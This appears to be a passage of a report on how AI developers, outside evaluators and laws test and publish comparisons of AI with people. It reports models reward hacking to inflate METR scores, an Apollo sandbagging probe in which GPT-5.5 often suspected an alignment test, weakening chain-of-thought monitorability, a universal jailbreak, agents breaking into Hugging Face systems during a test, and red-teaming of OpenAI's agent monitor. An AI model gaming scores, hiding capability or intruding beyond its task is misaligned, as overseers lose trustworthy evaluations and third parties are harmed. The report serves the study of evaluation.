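Technology may solve part of the problem. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a leading company's private model. It is working with four organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Cryptography keeps the questions in a sealed environment so nobody can use them to prepare a later model for the test.

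This method would let an outside body reuse a secret test for years. It could also have helped with FrontierMath, where OpenAI had access to many of the problems and could only promise not to train on them. But Flash Lite is a lightweight model, and the developer agreed to this test. The method protects the questions but does not require the developer to publish a bad score.

### Measuring automated research from the inside

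Some claims about AI and people depend on records only the developer has. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, and OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern. Both claims matter because a company whose AI can do research might improve its next models much faster.

Anthropic's index measures how much work the company hands over to Claude, but it doesn't compare Claude with a researcher. A manager may let an assistant lead a project because the assistant is better at it, or because the assistant is cheaper and the project isn't very important. To find out whether Claude does the work as well as researchers do, Anthropic would have to give both some of the same projects and have someone grade the results blind.

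The way a company counts projects can also change the AI's share of the work. Suppose people lead 90 projects and an AI leads 10, so the AI's share is 10%. The AI then starts 50 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. If every project counts equally, its share rises to 40%, although people still lead the same 90 projects. Weighting projects by importance would avoid this, but someone would have to judge how important each one is.

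Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This is a practical way to sort a large amount of work, but AI graders tend to favour models from their own family, and a small change in how the rater understands "leads" could change the result substantially. Anthropic could have its researchers rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often they agreed, along with the rating instructions and a few anonymised examples from either side of the cutoff. Outsiders still couldn't recompute the index without access to the company's records.

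The index should be read with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, which describes the model as far from substituting for the company's researchers. Both can be true, because a model can lead many well-defined pieces of work while people decide what is worth doing and notice when a result makes no sense.

OpenAI's word "intern" implies a comparison with a junior researcher. A fair test would give real interns and the system the same assignments, computing budget and amount of help from a supervisor. Help is especially important because a system that finishes a task after an experienced researcher has corrected it five times has shown less ability than one that finishes alone. Interns also learn during their stay, so a comparison in the first week might come out differently from one in the tenth. Without a comparison to interns, the label describes the kind of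 work OpenAI gives the system but can't show how well the system does it.

### Results that didn't flatter the publisher

Developers do sometimes publish disappointing results, as OpenAI did when Claude came first on GDPval. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released FACTS, a set of tests of whether models get facts right from memory, with a search engine, from a document they are given and when describing images. *Google reveals that leading AI chatbots still fail 30% of the time* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that no model scored above 69%. But Google's own Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, so the results still placed Google ahead of its competitors.

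Google took a greater risk with a reliability test on 24 November 2026. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions, some with images, that cover 20 basic abilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The test measures whether a model answers such questions and slight variations on them correctly every time.

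Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering correctly every time on just over 92% of the groups of easy questions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. When a model needed only one correct answer in several tries, the top twelve all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

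Small error rates explain how both results can be true. Suppose a model answers any question correctly 99% of the time and attempts each one ten times. It will almost certainly get each question right at least once, but it will get only about 90% of them right all ten times (0.99¹⁰). A company that runs the same simple task thousands of times a day will care much more about the second figure.

Google's announcement gives no score for people, so it doesn't show how Astra's reliability compares with theirs. People make careless mistakes too, especially when they answer similar easy questions over and over. Astra would be more reliable than people who got 85% of the questions right every time, but well behind people who got 99% right every time. Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If most contestants look for mistakes by one popular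 model, the new questions will be unfairly hard for that model.

Developers sometimes publish tests they don't win, as Google did when its model placed third out of about 18. That result did Google little harm, since third is respectable and Google gets credit for a useful test. OpenAI's disclosures for GPT-6 Astra are a better example of a developer reporting an unfavorable result. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they included a notable decline in how well monitors can oversee the model by reading its reasoning. This was a weakness in OpenAI's flagship model, and few customers would have noticed if the company had left the measure out.

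## What independent evaluators measure, and on what terms

A developer that tests its own model chooses the human participants, the test harness and which results to publish. An outside evaluator can make these choices instead, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known outside measurement is METR's time horizon, which uses people to measure how long tasks take instead of having them compete against AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

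METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take a working day or more. METR has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

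An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how fast the success rate falls each time the length doubles. METR picks the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the success rate is 50%.

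Suppose the best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Task length for a person | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The same model has a two-hour horizon at 50% and a 24-minute horizon at 80%.

A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people two hours, and those human times come only from people who finished. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model matches people on two-hour tasks. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since it may finish or give up within minutes.

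METR timed people who were skilled but new to the particular project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a two-hour task for a contractor would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The horizon is therefore closer to a comparison with a capable new hire than with an experienced colleague.

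### Too few long tasks

The method needs tasks long enough that the model fails them, and timing people on such tasks is expensive. When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

If the estimates for long tasks are twice the true times, the horizons of the strongest models will be up to twice as long as they should be. This would also distort the trend, because older models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks, which people have actually done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also uses estimated human times for its cyber ranges, the simulated networks that a model tries to break into. A claim that a model did a certain number of hours of expert work therefore depends on someone's judgement of how long an expert would need.

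Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% time horizon is longer than any task METR has tested, and small changes in the results change the estimate a lot. With β kept at 0.6, a model that solves 80% of tasks that take people 16 hours has a horizon of about 79 hours, while one that solves 90% has a horizon of about 203 hours. If there are ten tasks of that length, solving one more task accounts for that difference. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

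This gets worse when models reward hack, meaning they pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first calculated a horizon of roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and METR stopped counting those that came from reward hacking.

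In June 2026, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The higher figure is almost seven 40-hour weeks. Anyone who wanted to advertise the model could truthfully quote it and leave out the lower one. METR did not consider the June figures robust.

The time horizon is still useful for comparing models that METR tested in the same way. METR applies the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses to all the models in a batch, and it retested older models when it changed the suite in January. Developers were not this consistent in producing their own SWE-bench scores. But the long horizons of the newest models are weak evidence about how those models compare with people.

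### Expert persuaders and unpublished research questions

Outside evaluators have also tested AI directly against human experts. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, released the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the study, AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

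Canvassers and debaters make this a stronger comparison than crowd workers would. Canvassers are the better baseline because they ask strangers for money for a living, whereas debaters train to impress judges. Donations are also a better measure than survey answers because participants have to give up money. But a canvasser must also get strangers to stop and listen, which an experiment with willing participants doesn't test. And a ratio of three has little practical meaning without the amounts, because it could describe $3 against $1 or $30 against $10.

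In an earlier study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A canvasser who sticks to the facts is therefore at a disadvantage against a system that makes inaccurate claims.

AI did worse on research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

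Unpublished questions are a good defence against contamination. The original authors know best what a satisfactory answer requires, although they may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. The main limit is the small number of cases. Agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still be rejected twice in a row one time in four. Even so, the study is a closer test of whether AI can replace researchers than Anthropic's count of projects that Claude leads, because people outside the developer judged the finished work.

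### OpenAI's complaint about weak tests

OpenAI argues in its May 2026 guidance that outside evaluators can make a model look weaker than it is. Its main concern is the harness. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed long histories.

A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) it is allowed to use. When AISI raised the limit on one of its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound, which is right, because nobody knows where the improvement would have stopped.

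OpenAI recommends different set-ups for different claims. To measure the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the best harness and a budget that a capable user might spend. To compare two models, it should fix the tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or a standard set of harnesses) in advance. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra show how much a result can depend on the set-up.

The company also wants reports to cover anything that could have distorted the score. Reward hacking and contamination raise it, while refusals and unsolvable tasks lower it. A model can also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it believe that a high score might block its release or lead developers to remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least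 moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are therefore less reassuring than they appear, and Apollo could tell only because it saw the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's advice is technically sound, and some of it goes against the company's interests, since stronger elicitation in a safety test could trigger costly safeguards. But OpenAI can answer almost any disappointing capability score by saying the tester used the wrong harness. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. That is reasonable for measuring what customers can do with the model, but a comparison between companies would need an equally good tool for each rival.

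The guidance recommends that evaluators report the model's tools, attempts, time and cost, but not the equivalent facts about the people it is compared with. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and still compare a model that had 100 million tokens with an expert who had one afternoon.

### What evaluators say about time and access

Evaluators attribute weak tests to limited access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. These limits prevent them from running the long, expensive tests that OpenAI recommends, so developers cause part of the under-elicitation that they complain about.

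Good test material is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

More time wouldn't solve every problem with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the exact settings of a test.

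Late changes to a model can also make a test obsolete. When AISI examined GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version before release, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that the fix worked.

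A developer can also refuse access. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic let AISI test Claude Mythos 5 but withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from AISI's pre-release testing. Taxpayers, not developers, fund AISI, but it still needs developers' permission to run these tests. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because access is voluntary.

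### Who pays, and who approves publication

METR says in *Featured Research* that it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it free tokens and access to their models. METR also says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore probably keep operating after a dispute with any one developer, but it would lose early access to that developer's models.

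OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor OpenAI, but an evaluator that relies on the income may still worry about whether OpenAI will hire it again. Readers may also distrust a result once they learn who paid for the test, as with FrontierMath.

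Developers also decide whether testers can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI says it has made reasoning records available to METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

The most important term is the right to publish. In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One requires testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another allows academic researchers to publish results from publicly released versions. Under that agreement, a tester who found a problem before launch could repeat the test on the public model and publish the result. If OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime,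 the original finding would still need its approval.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists several reports that came out after such a review. The list can't show whether OpenAI blocked any others. The names of the testers aren't always public either. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British institutes as its testers, but companies could also answer that they preferred not to name theirs.

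METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the four developers could decide which parts of their non-public evidence METR could reveal, but they had no editorial control. METR stated that the developers had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers can't see the missing evidence, but they know from METR whether it mattered.

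METR does publish criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected in particular to Anthropic's reliance on a survey of how people used its model, because of the survey's sample size and wording, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. METR had seen this in a 2025 trial, where experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster but had actually taken 19% longer.

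Anthropic kept working with METR after the criticism, and METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn. This is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable review without losing all its access, at least with this developer.

Evaluators may also limit what they say without being ordered to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments.

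The evaluators stood by their findings and said the edits removed nothing else important. But they also admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Few evaluators are so open, and others probably feel the same pressure.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

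Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October.

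A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly challenge the redactions without revealing what they cover.

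Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides fixed the categories for redaction in advance. Anthropic therefore can't add a category after reading an unwelcome draft. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, can't see the team's work.

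Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic also chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

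OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
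| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team can use code, training data and reasoning records, and question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

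Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because it reduces the ambiguity that, in Dye's model, lets firms hide bad results.

Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her complaint and OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.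 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams too. The magazine has a possible conflict of interest because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left the company. Balesni said he had watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, but nobody had a good answer.

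OpenAI deserves credit for letting Apollo describe the limits in public, which allowed critics to compare the programme's terms with the pledge in detail. Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to what the two chief executives promised, but so far it covers only one evaluator.

By December 2026 the pledges had produced teams and contracts but few, if any, findings. METR's list of publications to 24 November includes the two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and an exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Judging by the titles, the list has no report by the team inside Anthropic. Transluce agreed to its six-week pilot in mid-November, so the pilot could finish around the new year at the earliest, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.

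The announced assignments concern whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch the misbehavior. These questions are more urgent than whether a model writes better contracts than a lawyer, and none of the assignments compares AI with people. But an embedded team would also be well placed to check claims about how AI compares with people. It could find out how many comparisons a developer ran before announcing one, or rate a sample of the projects that Claude is supposed to have led.

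### A proposal to take release tests away from developers

A more ambitious proposal is for third parties to run all the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model. The developer would give an auditor access to the model at least a week before launch and say which tests it wanted. The auditor would use a standard harness, plus the developer's own if there was one, and commit to publishing all the results on launch day. The auditors would be nonprofits funded by developers, governments and donors, with no developer represented on their boards.

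This would solve much of the trouble with SWE-bench and Astra's revised scores, because every model would be tested on the same version of a test and a developer couldn't drop a result after seeing it. Auditors could also run rival models on developers' private tests, including the GDPval tasks that OpenAI hasn't published.

Independent auditing could also make human baselines cheaper. An auditor could recruit a good group of lawyers or engineers once and compare every company's model with them for as long as the tasks stayed secret. Each developer now has to pay for its own experts, and the results aren't comparable because the experts and conditions differ.

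Under this proposal, though, developers would still choose the tests. A company could try its model on 30 benchmarks in private and then ask the auditor to run the 10 on which it did best. The auditor would publish all 10 results. To prevent this, the auditor would need a fixed list of tests for every model, and developers would have to accept it before they knew how their models would score.

A week may also be too short for any test that needs people. An auditor can run an automatic coding test overnight, but OpenAI needed about a working year of experts' time to grade one model on GDPval. Forty graders could do that in a little over a week if they were all free at the right time. If the launch slipped by a few days, the auditor would be paying experts to wait, and if the model changed at the last minute, the auditor would have to start again. Auditors also have difficulty verifying that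 the model they tested is the one customers get, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

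## Legal duties to test and to publish

A developer can turn down an outside auditor unless a law requires it to accept one. A law can require a developer to test a model, to compare it with people, to let an outsider check the test, or to publish the result. Any of these duties can exist without the others. For example, a law might require a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and to send the results to a regulator in confidence. The public would not see the results, and the test might not involve any human participants.

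Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

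*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or security. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | Test at all | Compare with people | Let an outsider check | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
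| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for systemic risks | No | Not required by the article | No, regulators keep the results confidential |
| EU code (optional) | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | Report it "where applicable" | Yes, with two exceptions | Full report to the regulator, public summary only where needed to manage risk |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | No | No, but it must say how far outsiders were involved | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
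| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, no specific test reported | None reported | External auditor | None reported |

None of the four statutes requires a developer to compare its model with people, so a company that says its model outperforms accountants has no duty under them to test that claim. The EU code comes closest to requiring such a comparison, but it is optional and concerns only systemic risks.

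### Europe's "where applicable"

Developers that sign the EU code must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before they put a model on the market. The report must describe how the model's test scores compare to human baselines "where applicable". The code doesn't define that phrase, which could mean "wherever a comparison would help" or "if you have a baseline". Under the second reading, a developer could avoid the duty by never testing humans. The first reading fits better with the code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

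The code is stricter about the rest of the report. It calls for all results relevant to understanding the risks, which leaves less room for selective reporting. It also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues had found no example questions in the three public reports they reviewed. The code's glossary lists ways to show that a test is sound, including large enough samples, blind grading and keeping test data out of training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must also use methods that minimise under-elicitation.

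Outside evaluators must normally assess the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the two exceptions: the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

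After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against an evaluator for publishing findings, as long as the evaluator follows certain rules. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for evaluators than the OpenAI agreement that required written approval for any publication.

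But most of this information goes to the regulator. The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that California requires public reports, whereas the EU Act requires disclosure to regulators. The code asks for public summaries only as far as they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public might therefore never see a human baseline that the AI Office has on file.

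The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, still have to show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

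### How the state laws work

California's law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the law doesn't prescribe any test. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. New York and Illinois copied this approach almost word for word. Illinois also calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims more easily.

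A developer can become legally bound to run a human baseline by promising one in its framework. If, for example, it promises to compare every new model with 20 virologists and then skips the comparison, it has broken its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can also drop the promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

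The laws refer to human ability only in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers can't easily judge whether help is expert-level without knowing how well experts do, but none of the laws requires them to measure that.

All three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could be breaking the law if it announced that its model had less knowledge about making pathogens than a biology student when its own tests showed the opposite. The ban would not normally cover a false claim that the model wrote better contracts than a lawyer, or most claims by a small company that builds a product on somebody else's model.

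The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, an EU fine of 3% would be $600 million.

### Who checks

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The California Assembly considered a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law also dropped an audit requirement.

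*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside checks, California can enforce SB 53 only in fairly flagrant cases. It quotes a report commissioned by California's governor that used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

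In Illinois, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

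The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not how capable the model is. If the developer commits in its framework to a comparison with 20 virologists, the auditor can confirm that 20 virologists took part. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the virologists had enough time and tried hard, or whether the test measured anything useful.

There may also be a shortage of auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. AI auditors have until 2028 to develop the generally accepted auditing standards that the law calls for. Financial auditors took decades to develop theirs.

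### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

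An external auditor could investigate claims that a model matches professionals, as could the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company that refused to let the auditor investigate, or refused to publish the auditor's findings, would face no legal penalty under the accord.

### The robot lawyer

US advertising law is much more relevant to everyday claims comparing AI with people. It applies to companies of any size, even when no catastrophe is involved.

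DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised to replace the "$200-billion-dollar legal industry" with AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of deceiving customers. According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's and hadn't employed any lawyers.

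The FTC finalised its settlement order with DoNotPay early in 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services. It can't advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. Because the case was settled, no court decided how good that evidence would have to be.

Under the FTC's longstanding policy on advertising, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC therefore didn't need to prove that the chatbot was worse than a lawyer. A company that says its product is "as good as a lawyer" without checking has broken the rule even if the claim turns out to be right. The duty to test arises only when a company makes such a claim, so a developer that never publicly compares its product with lawyers doesn't have to test it against them.

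Advertising law doesn't require companies to publish their evidence. They can keep it private and show it to the FTC if asked. They also don't have to announce a comparison that their product lost, but a company that claimed its product matched lawyers after it had lost to them would risk legal action.

### What a claim to match professionals would need

The FTC decides case by case how much evidence this kind of claim needs. It considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. A claim to diagnose illness as well as a doctor would need stronger evidence than a claim to write birthday cards as well as a poet. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it.

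A sensible test of the claim that a product "drafts contracts as well as a lawyer" would give the product and a group of practising contract lawyers the same instructions, and have other lawyers grade the work blind. The company should test the version it sells, with the settings customers get. A good score on GDPval wouldn't justify claiming that the product can replace a lawyer, who also has to question clients and notice what they have left out.

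The sample also has to be large enough to show that the two are close. Suppose the product and the lawyers each produce acceptable contracts 80% of the time. With 40 contracts on each side, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 40) ≈ 17.5 points.

The test might well find no significant difference even if the product were 17 points worse than the lawyers. To reduce that margin to 5 points, the company would need about 490 contracts on each side. Microsoft's 2018 claim of "human parity" in translation rested on the same kind of non-significant result. A company that wants to claim equality should decide in advance how large a gap still counts as equal, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller.

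A second FTC case shows that running a test isn't always enough. In 2025 the agency accused Workado of claiming 98% accuracy for its tool for spotting AI-written text. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. According to the FTC, the company had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing but advertised the tool for a much wider range of material. A medical AI that does well on puzzles from medical journals and is then sold for use with ordinary patients raises a similar problem.

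Much still depends on where and how a company makes its claim. The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a footnote may not correct a misleading headline. But a claim like "the smartest assistant ever" is probably too vague to test. The rules are also less clear for a research paper or an employee's boast on social media than for a page that sells subscriptions.

### Companies selling shares

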